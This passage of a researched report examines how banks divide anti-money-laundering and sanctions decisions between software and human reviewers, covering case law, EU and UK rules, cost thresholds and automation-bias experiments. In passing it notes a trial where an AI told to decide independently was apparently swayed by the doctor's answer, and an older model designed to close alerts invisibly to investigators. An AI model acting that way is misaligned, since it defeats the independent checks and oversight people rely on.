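An AI agent goes a step further by choosing what to investigate next. In *AMLBench* (2026), a test based on real cryptocurrency crimes, the agent starts with a few clues, requests some transactions, and uses what it reads to decide what to request next. It repeats this until it submits an answer. A human investigator follows money in much the same way, but more slowly.

Agents can also search for news about a customer. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built one that searches the web, reads what it finds and calculates a risk score. They report that it can distinguish sanctioned and other high-risk people from people with clean records, whose names came from academic sources. A bank has the harder task of distinguishing Haddad from a criminal with almost the same name, and an academic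 with an extensive public record may be easier to identify than a dental technician.

Banks already use such tools on real alerts. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). A bank could save this time whether or not a person still closes each alert. OCBC says that its trained analysts still make the final decisions. Regulators short of staff are building their own agents to supervise banks, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026), but that doesn't mean they approve of banks using agents to clear customers.

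Automated systems were closing alerts without human review before the current agents existed. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a model that closed some alerts before investigators saw them, to reduce their workload. One member of staff said it was meant to be "completely invisible to investigators", who were not accountable for what it closed. Investigators wrote down why they closed an alert, but the model left only a score. An auditor or investigator who later needed to know why the bank had dismissed an alert would learn little from the score.

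A language model could write the missing explanation, but someone would still have to judge whether it was true. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success now depends less on getting information quickly than on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. If so, banks that use AI agents will need fewer but better reviewers.

### One mistake, repeated for everyone

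Misconfigured software makes the same mistake every day, while a tired reviewer may make it only on some days. In July 2017 Starling Bank began screening individual customers only against listed people with British citizenship or residency, who made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the British sanctions list, or just over 1 percent. The error lasted until early 2023, while the bank grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million.

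Starling repeated the check every 14 days, so the real Kareem Hadad, with no British connection, could have passed it about 140 times. More reviewers wouldn't have helped, because they would never have received an alert about him. From July 2022 to January 2023 the system raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers, and nobody noticed because the bank didn't track the number. At least one listed person opened an account. The FCA said the bank had left the financial system "wide open to criminals" and fined it almost £29 million. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

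People had several chances to find the fault. Starling kept no record of testing the screening when it was installed or later. In March 2021 the FCA had told the bank that its screening checked customers only against listed people with links to Britain.

Supporters of automation can also point to how quickly a faulty system can be fixed. Starling corrected the settings on 10 February 2023 and screened all 3.5 million customers again within two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts for staff to review. Retraining hundreds of inconsistent reviewers would have taken much longer, and nobody could have been sure that it had worked. The review of almost four million old payments was slower. It raised 795,712 alerts and took sixteen months.

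Automated checks can also help a bank meet its own obligations, as another of Starling's failures shows. In 2021 it agreed with the FCA not to open accounts for high-risk customers, but then opened 54,359 such accounts. Managers hadn't told the engineers responsible for the changes about the restriction. Breaches fell sharply after the bank introduced daily automated compliance tests.

#### Buckingham Palace

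Monzo's failure began in early 2019, when it stopped requiring applicants to pass an address check because it had concluded that the check was a poor guide to criminality. The software still compared a selfie video with an identity document, but it accepted customers who gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own offices.

Monzo's concern was reasonable, because about 20 percent of its existing customers had failed the address check, and most of them were presumably honest. But 47 percent of the customers it considered higher risk had failed it too, which suggests that the check was somewhat useful. Monzo could have offered people who failed it another way to prove where they lived.

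Monzo relied instead on monitoring payments after the account opened. But it hadn't asked customers about their jobs or what they wanted the account for, so it often couldn't tell what was normal for them. The FCA fined Monzo £21 million in 2025. By then the bank had reviewed 217,000 customers and closed the accounts of 44,163 of them. Because it had accepted customers so easily, it turned many away only after they had money in their accounts, when losing an account does more harm.

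The FCA said this was its tenth fine in four years on a bank with weak financial-crime controls. Banks can respond to such fines by flagging more people when they should be checking whether the system works.

### More reports, and machines that agree

When a task takes less time, people may also do more of it. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes software that drafts suspicious activity reports. Six experienced investigators rated its drafts 70 percent for completeness and put the time saved at 61 percent. At that saving, the same staff could write about two and a half times as many reports. Since the American authorities already leave many reports unread, the extra ones might make the useful ones harder to find.

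This is a prediction, since the study didn't measure how many reports a bank files after buying such software. Investigators could spend the time saved on difficult cases instead, but that seems less likely while regulators punish banks for failing to file reports and ignore worthless ones.

Using one model to screen customers and another to review the alerts creates a different risk. If both models were trained on similar data and are given the same records, both may flag Haddad's inheritance as likely laundering, and their agreement would increase confidence in that conclusion while adding little information.

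A simulation by Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra reviews. Artificial reviewers, each right 75 percent of the time, voted until one answer led by three votes. When the votes were independent, the result was right 96 percent of the time. When each vote had a 30 percent chance of copying the one before, accuracy fell to 88 percent and the number of wrong results nearly tripled.

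The simulation didn't involve language models, and people share errors too. Michigan's investigators all followed the same flow charts. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis advise hiding earlier votes from later reviewers, which would also help a human who might otherwise defer to the machine. But two similar models could still make the same errors. Like a human reviewer, the second model would do better with evidence that the first one lacked.

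### Tasks the argument establishes for machines

The case for relying on machines is strongest where the right answer follows from recorded facts. Software should compare names, dates of birth and other identifiers, and rule out a match when reliable details clearly conflict. A person who repeats that comparison adds delay and occasional mistakes. Software should also rescreen customers when the lists change, provided somebody tests it with names it should catch.

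There is a good case for using learned models instead of many fixed rules to decide which alerts people read first. The OCBC figures are encouraging and consistent with the results on artificial data, though a bank would need to check that they hold for its own customers. Language models can usefully collect documents, find contradictions and draft a recommendation, but they should have to look for innocent explanations as well as red flags.

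Machines should also monitor other machines. A simple program that raised an alarm when Starling's sanctions alerts stopped could have exposed the fault months earlier. Such a check needs no judgement about any customer, and people are bad at noticing when something doesn't happen.

The evidence doesn't yet justify letting an agent close ambiguous alerts alone. The OCBC results cover only customers whom the model flagged, so they can't show how many mules it missed. A bank could justify giving agents that role if experienced people checked a random sample of the closed alerts, without seeing the agent's reasons, and found few mistakes. Legal limits aside, automating refusals and exits would require even stronger evidence, because an error harms an innocent customer, who may hold the only document that would correct it.

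## What human review does the law require?

From July 2027, EU law will require "meaningful human intervention" when a bank uses software to accept, refuse or drop a customer. Until then, customers in the EU depend mainly on general data protection law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. Britain has relaxed that restriction, and the United States has no general right to human review. It is unclear how much an employee must do for a review to count, and most of the answers so far come from disputes over loans, credit cards and Uber drivers.

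### The EU's rule for banks

The rule closest to Karim Haddad's case is Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024). It lets banks and other covered firms make decisions with automated systems, including AI, under these conditions:

- The system may use only data that the firm obtained through its customer checks.
- Any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer needs "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". So does a decision to check a customer more or less thoroughly, or to carry out a one-off transaction for someone without an account.
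- The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

The regulation applies from 10 July 2027. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* still gave that date in November 2026. Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* explains that the regulation adds to the EU's general data protection law without replacing it.

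Accuracy and appropriateness are separate tests. A reviewer who confirms that Haddad received a sum many times his salary must still decide whether closing his account is a sensible response, which depends on where the money came from.

The rule covers acceptances as well as refusals, which is a problem for banks that want software to approve ordinary customers by itself. A bank might argue that its staff intervene meaningfully when they set the thresholds and check a sample of approvals. That would make mass approval practical, but the argument fits poorly with the text, which requires the intervention for "any decision". If the argument worked for approvals, a bank could also use it to let software refuse people.

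Some steps in Haddad's case are not on the list at all:

| Step | Does Article 76(5) require human intervention? |
|---|---|
| Software opens his account | Yes |
| A high risk score leads the bank to demand more documents | Yes |
| Software closes an alert on him | Not listed |
| The bank holds a payment or freezes the account | Not listed |
| The bank closes the account | Yes |
| The bank reports him to the authorities | Not listed, but a compliance officer must send the report |

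An AI agent could therefore wrongly close an alert on the real Kareem Hadad without breaching this rule. The bank would still have a separate duty to assess his payments against everything it knows about him.

The European Parliament and Council also allowed banks to form partnerships to share information about risky customers, but a bank may not refuse or drop someone on the basis of shared information that it has not assessed itself. It must record that the information came from the partnership. Banks may share the output of AI systems only if those systems had adequate human oversight. These rules would not have bound Monzo, a British bank, but they prohibit the mistake it made with Ms M.

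Another provision bans firms from processing this data for commercial purposes. A manager who closes Haddad's account because his alerts are expensive to review might be breaching that ban, though the bank could reply that it was managing risk.

#### The 2026 guidance

In September 2026, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, finished its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), which set out the information firms must collect about customers under the regulation. The European Commission still has to adopt them.

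On 2 December AMLA published its final guidelines on monitoring customers after they open an account. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, reports that the authority considered prescribing which sources firms must consult but settled on general principles. When a firm has to verify information, "a customer's statement alone should not be considered sufficient". Haddad could not clear himself just by saying he had sold his mother's flat, but the contract would probably be enough.

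Article 76 does not require AMLA to write standards or guidelines, as other articles of the regulation do, so the meaning of "meaningful" will probably come from data protection law, where regulators and courts have argued about it for years.

### When software alone decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), an article by a company that sells risk scores, says that refusing to take on a customer typically has such an effect.

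A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, and Article 76(5) appears to be such a law.

Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a decision is still based "solely" on automated processing if a bank employee just clicks "approve" after it. To avoid Article 22, the bank must involve someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that involvement must be more than "a token gesture".

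#### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of a loan applicant whom a lender had turned down after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied the score. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

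Suppose Haddad's bank buys its risk scores from another company and refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score above 80. The score then looks like the decision, even if an employee signs each refusal. If employees read the files and refuse only 60 of every 100, the score looks more like one piece of evidence. The Court did not give a refusal rate that separates the two cases. A high rate of agreement may also mean that the score is very accurate, since careful reviewers would usually agree with such a score.

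Meelo concludes that a firm can't avoid responsibility by buying the score from someone else. The company sells explainable scores, so it has a motive to stress the danger of opaque ones, but its reading of the judgment seems right.

#### Two Uber cases

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said a team of specialists had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court decided that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. In particular, Uber had not established what its reviewers knew or what qualifications they had.

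The other case concerned decisions that no person reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, gives the reason in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) as "the complete absence of human intervention". Meelo describes the fine as a penalty for superficial reviews, but that description fits the 2023 ruling better.

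Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber's systems suspended drivers for reasons such as a suspected detour to inflate the fare. Uber said these suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which the Dutch regulator disputes. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says Uber has appealed and no court has given a final ruling.

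The fine matters to bank customers because the authority counted temporary suspensions as serious decisions. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. Freezing Haddad's account can stop him from paying his rent, so it would probably count too. The GDPR might then protect him where Article 76(5) does not.

But a bank could argue that the law authorised the freeze, a defence that Uber lacked. From July 2027 the anti-money-laundering regulation will require a bank to hold a payment that it knows or suspects is criminal until it has sent a report. If the authorities give no contrary instructions within three working days, the bank may assess the risk and release the money. The argument is weaker if a filter has only flagged the payment as unusual, since that isn't the same as suspecting a crime, or if the bank freezes the whole account or keeps it frozen for months without an instruction.

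#### Hamburg's unexplained refusals

A firm can also break the law by failing to explain an automated decision. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit records, and the company did not properly explain why when they asked.

Earlier that year, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice had ruled that people can demand an explanation of how the software actually used their data, and that a copy of the formula isn't enough. It may help to tell the person how different information would have changed the result. For Haddad, a useful explanation might be that the payment raised his score above the limit and that proof of the flat's sale would have brought it back down.

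### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act describes human oversight in more detail than the GDPR does, but it probably won't apply to most compliance screening. The people overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Firms must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are sensible, though experiments suggest that telling reviewers about automation bias doesn't eliminate it.

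The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, but exempts software that detects financial fraud. It also leaves out software that only confirms a person's identity, such as the software that compares Haddad's selfie with his passport. The list doesn't mention banks' screening for sanctions or money laundering. A bank that also used a screening score to decide on a loan might still fall under the Act.

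Oddly for customers, the Act's oversight duty covers a model that stops Haddad from borrowing money, but not a fraud filter that stops him from using his own. Legislators had an understandable reason not to slow down fraud detection, and the GDPR still applies to the filter. But losing access to their own money can harm customers more than being refused a loan.

The AI Act's oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Banks will therefore have to comply with Article 76(5) almost five months before that duty begins.

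Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's "main elements". Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025), written before the postponement, says this right starts in August 2026. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, it probably has little effect until the postponed rules apply. The firm adds that the GDPR already implies a right to an explanation, which is more useful to a bank customer because it doesn't depend on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems.

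### Explaining a decision without revealing a suspicion

Under the anti-money-laundering regulation, a bank must explain its decisions to customers but also keep its suspicions secret, and these duties can conflict.

Article 76(5) makes an exception to the right to an explanation only "in relation to a report". The secrecy rule in Article 73 is broader and forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has assessed a payment for signs of crime, that it has sent or will send a report, or that an analysis may take place.

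Suppose a reviewer assesses the money from the flat and finds too little to justify a report, but the bank closes Haddad's account anyway because it considers him too risky. Without a report, he seems entitled to an explanation, but an honest one would reveal the assessment, which the bank must not disclose. The regulation doesn't state which rule prevails. Until a court or regulator decides, banks will probably say as little as possible, because breaching secrecy is a greater risk to them than disappointing a customer.

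Even a failed identity check can create this conflict. If the bank becomes suspicious because it can't complete its checks, it has to report that suspicion.

A bank has to withhold its reasons from some innocent customers, because if it stayed silent only with suspects, its silence would alert them. But many decisions have nothing to do with suspicion, and the need for secrecy doesn't justify refusing to explain those. If the bank refused Haddad because his kitchen was too dark for the camera, it could tell him so and offer another way to prove his identity. The EU's older rules on basic accounts similarly require a bank to give the specific reason for a refusal in writing, unless doing so would conflict with national security, public policy or anti-money-laundering law.

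The bank can also learn more from Haddad without revealing a suspicion. Banks ask customers where their money comes from as part of ordinary checks. The bank could presumably ask him for documents about a large payment, in the same words it uses with everyone, and not mention the alert. This would not explain the bank's decision to him, but he would have a chance to prevent a mistake.

If the customer can't see the file, somebody else may have to check it. The secrecy rule lets banks disclose these assessments to their supervisors, so an inspector could read what the reviewer wrote and judge whether it supported the closure. That protects customers only if inspectors look for wrongful closures as well as for criminals the bank missed.

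### Britain and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with a looser rule, which took effect in February 2026. Firms may now let software alone make most decisions that seriously affect people, but they must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

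The British Act treats a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It also requires firms to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, and lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

A British bank could therefore let software refuse Haddad and involve a person only if he objects, while an EU bank will need human intervention either way. The British approach saves employees from reading thousands of files that nobody disputes, and a customer who objects may bring new evidence. But it relies on people to challenge refusals, and many won't bother or won't know how.

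Separate British rules on account closures require banks to give generally 90 days' notice and a reason specific enough for the customer to understand, for contracts made since 28 April 2026. The rules include exemptions for suspected serious crime, and a bank need not give a reason if doing so would be illegal. Closures in these cases are the most likely to result from a suspicion raised by an automated system.

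American law focuses on the accuracy of the data and the reasons for a decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank that refuses Haddad because of a report from a credit bureau, or from an agency that keeps records of past bank accounts, must tell him which company supplied it. He can then dispute mistakes in the report, as Sergio Ramirez tried to do with TransUnion. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Neither law requires a person to make the decision. A bank that closes a current account because of its own monitoring may not have to give the customer a reason under either law.

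Regulators have sometimes required individual firms to use human review. For example, one order stopped Bank of America from freezing accounts solely because of an automated filter, but it does not bind other banks.

In an August 2025 executive order on "fair banking", President Trump told regulators to stop citing risk to a bank's reputation to discourage it from serving lawful customers, and to look for banks that had dropped people because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Two federal bank regulators proposed a rule on reputation risk that October. In December one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries.

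The order is about a bank's motives. If software wrongly flagged Haddad's inheritance as money laundering and the bank closed his account in good faith, he would have no obvious case under the order, which gives him no right to a human reviewer.

### A right to reach a person

Some newer laws give people the right to speak to an employee, but the employee may have no power to change a compliance decision. Under the EU's rules on financial services sold at a distance, which have applied since June 2026, a customer can ask to speak to a person if the firm uses a chatbot or a similar tool to explain a product. The customer can do this before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The right is meant to help people understand what they are buying, so Haddad could ask someone about the account's fees, but the rules don't entitle him to a review of a sanctions match.

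EU rules on consumer credit, which have applied since November 2026, go further. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, the borrower can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation and a review of the decision. These rules are much closer to what Haddad needs, but they apply only to loans.

Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 is broader than either. Large companies and providers of basic services must let callers speak to a person. They have until late December 2026 to adapt, so the law's effects are not yet known. The law addresses "doom loops", but it doesn't give the employee who answers the power to lift a restriction on Haddad's account.

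### Proving that a review was meaningful

The GDPR requires firms to be able to show that they comply with it, and the Amsterdam court ruled against Uber partly because the company couldn't show what its reviewers knew. A bank therefore needs evidence of how its staff reviewed a case, as well as a policy requiring them to do so. Paperjam's *Risque anti-blanchiment* describes a similar shift in AMLA's new guidelines on risk assessment, which require firms to show that their controls reduce laundering.

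Meelo proposes that a review is real only if the analyst understands the score, has the information and time to question it, and can decide differently. The article *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* adds the reviewer's competence, knowledge and moral character, and cites the Spanish data protection agency's view that qualifications and diligence matter. It is hard to see how a bank could document moral character, though it can document training.

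The anti-money-laundering regulation already requires some of the evidence. When a bank assesses a suspicion, it must record the information it considered and the result, even if it sends no report. It has to keep these records unredacted for five years after it refuses the customer or the relationship ends. But a record of the information considered can be a single line. To prove that a person had a real influence on the decision, a bank would probably need most of the following:

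| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The software's output, reasons and version | What the reviewer was asked to judge | Whether the reasons were true |
| The documents she opened | That she had evidence beyond the score | Whether she understood it |
| The time she spent | Whether a proper check was possible | Whether she made one |
| Her training and authority | That she could have changed the outcome | Whether her managers would have objected |
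| Her decision and reasons | What she weighed, including innocent explanations | Whether she wrote them to fit the score |
| How often reviewers disagree with the software | Whether reviews ever change anything | Whether the changes were right |

The bank's record of closing Haddad's account could show either of two reviews. In the first, the reviewer opened the file for nine seconds, looked only at the score and wrote "agree, high risk". In the second, she spent twenty minutes on the file, noted that a property sale might explain the payment, asked for the contract and received no reply after two reminders. Only the second review gives the bank much of a case that a person made the decision. Even then, the closure might be a mistake, because Haddad could have been ill or the messages could have gone to an old address.

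The rate at which reviewers disagree with the software is useful evidence because a very low rate is hard to explain away. Suppose one in ten of the software's recommendations to close an account is wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. They should then change about five recommendations in every hundred. If errors are independent, the chance that they change none in a hundred is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. A bank whose reviewers changed none would have to show that its software was far more accurate than this. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that the reviewers weren't finding the errors.

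A target for how often reviewers disagree with the software would be a mistake, because they could meet it by overruling the software at random. They could also meet a minimum review time by leaving a file open while doing something else. An inspector could learn more by choosing twenty closures and asking each reviewer what evidence would have changed her mind. The reviewer in the second record, for example, could point to the missing contract.

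## How should cases be divided between machine and reviewer?

A bank should send a case to a reviewer when the review costs less than the mistakes it would prevent. With reasonable estimates of these costs, software accepts most customers by itself, reviewers examine the doubtful ones, and software refuses almost nobody by itself. This result depends on the cost the bank assigns to a wrongful refusal. If the bank counts only its own losses, refusing an innocent customer can be cheaper than reviewing the case.

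### Accept, refuse or refer

The bank has three choices for each customer. If *p* is the probability that the customer is an offender, the expected costs are:

accepting = p × cost of a missed offender

refusing = (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful refusal

referring = cost of a review

The last line assumes, for now, a reviewer who is always right. The bank picks the cheapest option.

Researchers call this a reject option because the model can decline to make a prediction (the term does not refer to rejecting customers). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work published in 1970, including a paper by Chow, after whom the rule is named. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives general formulas for the thresholds when the two kinds of error have different costs.

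Suppose a missed offender costs a bank £10,000, a wrongful refusal £500 and a review £20. Let *p* be the probability that a customer is an offender. Accepting the customer is cheaper than a review when *p* × £10,000 is less than £20, which means *p* is below 0.002. Refusing is cheaper than a review when (1 − *p*) × £500 is less than £20, which means *p* is above 0.96. The bank should refer everyone in between to a reviewer.

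At the invented bank described earlier, a customer without an alert has about a one in 9,500 chance of being an offender, so the software should accept them. Karim Haddad has an alert and a 1.8 percent chance. Accepting him has an expected cost of £180 and refusing him £491, so a £20 review is much cheaper than either. Few customers would reach the 96 percent chance needed to justify automatic refusal. Analysts confirmed 89 percent of the alerts from OCBC's model for finding money mules, which is still below that threshold.

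These prices are invented, and nobody has a good figure for the harm a missed launderer does. But the upper threshold doesn't depend on that figure. If a missed launderer cost £100,000, the bank should accept fewer people without a review, but it should still refuse nobody below 96 percent without one.

The probabilities are harder to get right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which never happens in practice. But the bank only needs to know which side of each threshold a customer falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. Whether Haddad's chance is 1 percent or 5 percent makes no difference, because both are on the same side of each threshold. A risk score of 80 out of 100 is not a probability, however, and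 a bank that treats it as one will put the thresholds in the wrong place.

Some cases need a human reviewer whatever their score. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones. Haddad's inheritance is ambiguous because an honest property sale and a laundered payment can look the same in the bank's records. An applicant with a new kind of residence permit is unfamiliar. The training data may contain no such permits, but the model can still return a high-confidence score. A bank can guard against this with a separate filter that compares each case with the training data and sends the reviewer any that differ too much.

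### When a wrongful refusal costs the bank £20

Suppose the same bank counts only the £20 profit it loses by refusing an innocent applicant. The applicant bears the other harms, such as late rent or a delayed house purchase. Refusing now costs the bank (1 − p) × £20, which is never more than the £20 price of a review, so a review is never worth paying for. The bank accepts every applicant whose p is below about 0.2 percent and refuses the rest.

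For Haddad, refusal costs £19.64. The bank turns away a man who is 98 percent likely to be innocent and saves 36 pence.

The bank over-relies on an automated refusal here even though its software estimates the risk correctly and no reviewer has automation bias. Better training for reviewers wouldn't help Haddad, because the bank never sends them his file. The prices would have to change instead. At £5, a review would be worth buying for anyone whose estimated risk is between 0.05 and 75 percent.

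Compensation could also change the bank's calculation, even if few people received it. Monzo paid Ms M £500 over its wrongful fraud marker. If one in 25 wrongly refused customers got that much, the average cost of a wrongful refusal would rise by £20, to £40. The bank would then refer everyone between 0.2 and 50 percent, including Haddad.

The FCA found that banks turned customers away because of the cost of the extra checks those customers needed. The model explains why a bank might do that without believing that the customers were criminals, though no study here shows that banks make the exact calculation in the model.

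### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers are fallible, so a review costs more than the £20 fee. Take the reviewers described earlier, who clear 95 percent of innocent customers and confirm 80 percent of offenders. The expected cost of a referral becomes:

£20 + (p × 20% × cost of a missed offender) + ((1 − p) × 5% × cost of a wrongful refusal)

The thresholds then move a long way:

| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Reviewer | Accept below | Refuse above |
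|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | Always right | 0.2% | 96% |
| £20 | Always right | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| £500 | Fallible | 0.6% | 18% |
| £5,000 | Fallible | 3.3% | 70% |

If reviewers are fallible and a wrongful refusal is priced at £500, then under the rule the bank should refuse a customer with a 20 percent chance of being an offender, although four in five such customers are innocent. This is because reviewers let through one offender in five, at a cost of £10,000 each. A bank that finds these refusals unacceptable is in effect treating £500 as too low a price. At £5,000, which may be closer to the harm when someone loses a home purchase, the bank should refer that customer to a reviewer. It should also accept Haddad without a review, because a fallible reviewer might wrongly refuse him.

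Of the roughly 3,200 flagged customers whom these reviewers would refuse at the invented bank, about 2,500 would still be innocent.

Having a second reviewer read the same files is not a good remedy. If the second reviewer's errors were independent of the first's, the bank would rescue about 2,370 innocent customers, worth £1.19 million at £500 each, but it would also let in 144 more offenders, at a cost of £1.44 million. An appeal can do better because innocent customers have more reason to appeal than offenders do, and they may have documents that the bank has never seen.

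### Letting software accept but not refuse

The thresholds suggest that software should have much more freedom to accept customers than to refuse them. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, reached a similar result by asking when a firm has enough evidence to automate each action. In Deng's method, people check a random sample of cases, including ones the software would decide alone. The software may act alone on a range of scores only if those checks show, with high confidence, that its error rate is below a set limit, and analysts handle all other cases.

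Deng tested this on past records of online payments, European card payments and bitcoin transactions. Automatically approved transactions could include at most 2 percent fraud, or 0.1 percent for the card payments, and automatically blocked transactions could include at most 5 percent innocent ones. The evidence supported automatic approval in all three sets of records, but automatic blocking only for bitcoin.

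In one day of online payments, the software approved 2,777 of 3,267 and sent the other 490 to analysts, who also checked 308 of the approvals at random. Analysts handled about a quarter of the payments in total. Forty-one of the approved payments (1.5 percent) later proved fraudulent.

Checking a larger sample of the online payments sometimes reduced the analysts' total work. With a 5 percent sample, they had to review 27 percent of all cases, because the software often had too little evidence to act alone. A 10 percent sample reduced this to 23 percent, but a 30 percent sample raised it to 38 percent because the checks took up the time that automation had saved.

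Analysts reviewed 46 percent of the card payments on average, but in the worst 5 percent of hours they had to review all of them. A bank that staffed for the average would either build up a queue in those hours or rush the reviews.

These results come from simulated checks on old data and concern transactions, not decisions to accept or drop a customer. The 2 percent limit is ten times the 0.2 percent threshold above. When Deng applied a 0.1 percent limit to the online payments, the software could not act alone on any of them.

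#### Sampling the clearances

A bank that lets software clear people needs to check some of those cleared, since nobody else will report the mistaken clearances. *You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, notes that people checking documents will probably hear from the owner if they reject a genuine one, but may never find out that they accepted a fake.

Deng gives a formula for the smallest sample that could justify automation. If *a* is the highest acceptable error rate, *n* is the number of checks, and every check finds no error, 95 percent confidence requires:

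(1 − a)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 0.2 percent, *n* is about 1,500. At £20 each, these checks would cost £30,000, which a large bank can afford. But they would work only if the checkers recognised offenders, because checkers who missed one in five would make the software look safer than it was.

Sampling is much worse at measuring a very low error rate. The invented bank's software misses 100 offenders among about 949,000 customers without alerts, so a random sample of 10,000 of these customers would contain about one offender. The bank could take more of its sample from customers just below the alert threshold, provided it allowed for this when calculating the overall rate.

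The evidence also goes out of date as criminals change their methods. Deng proves that past checks can't guarantee today's error rate unless the firm assumes some limit on how fast the risk is changing. If that limit is too low, the firm can authorise software that is no longer safe. In one simulation, assuming half the true rate of change led to unsafe authorisations up to 61 percent of the time.

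### What the reviewer sees first

One popular remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers with the image. The others gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's, and could then change them.

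Participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their first answers, and they took no longer. Fogliato and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with members of the public, in which the same step slightly improved predictions, made no difference, or reduced reliance on wrong advice.

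A randomised trial with 70 American doctors gives little more support. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report scores of 85 percent for doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent for those who gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9 percentage points. The AI in this trial was very good, so doctors had little to gain from resisting it.

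In the trial, the researchers told the AI to reach its own answer before considering the doctor's, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. A bank that wants two independent opinions should therefore also hide the reviewer's notes from the model.

Having the reviewer record a judgement before she sees the score is most useful when she has evidence that the model lacks, such as Haddad's sale contract. It has little value when she is only comparing the same two dates of birth as the model. But a bank could still require it in a random sample of all cases, because otherwise the bank can't tell whether seeing the score changed her mind.

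#### A yes or no instead of a score

Banks can also change how much detail the machine gives. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real loan applications and earned ten cents for every correct decision. The specialists made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order:

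| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 68% |
| AI's estimated probability of repayment | about 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 30% | about 69% |
| Whether it was above 70% | about 67% |

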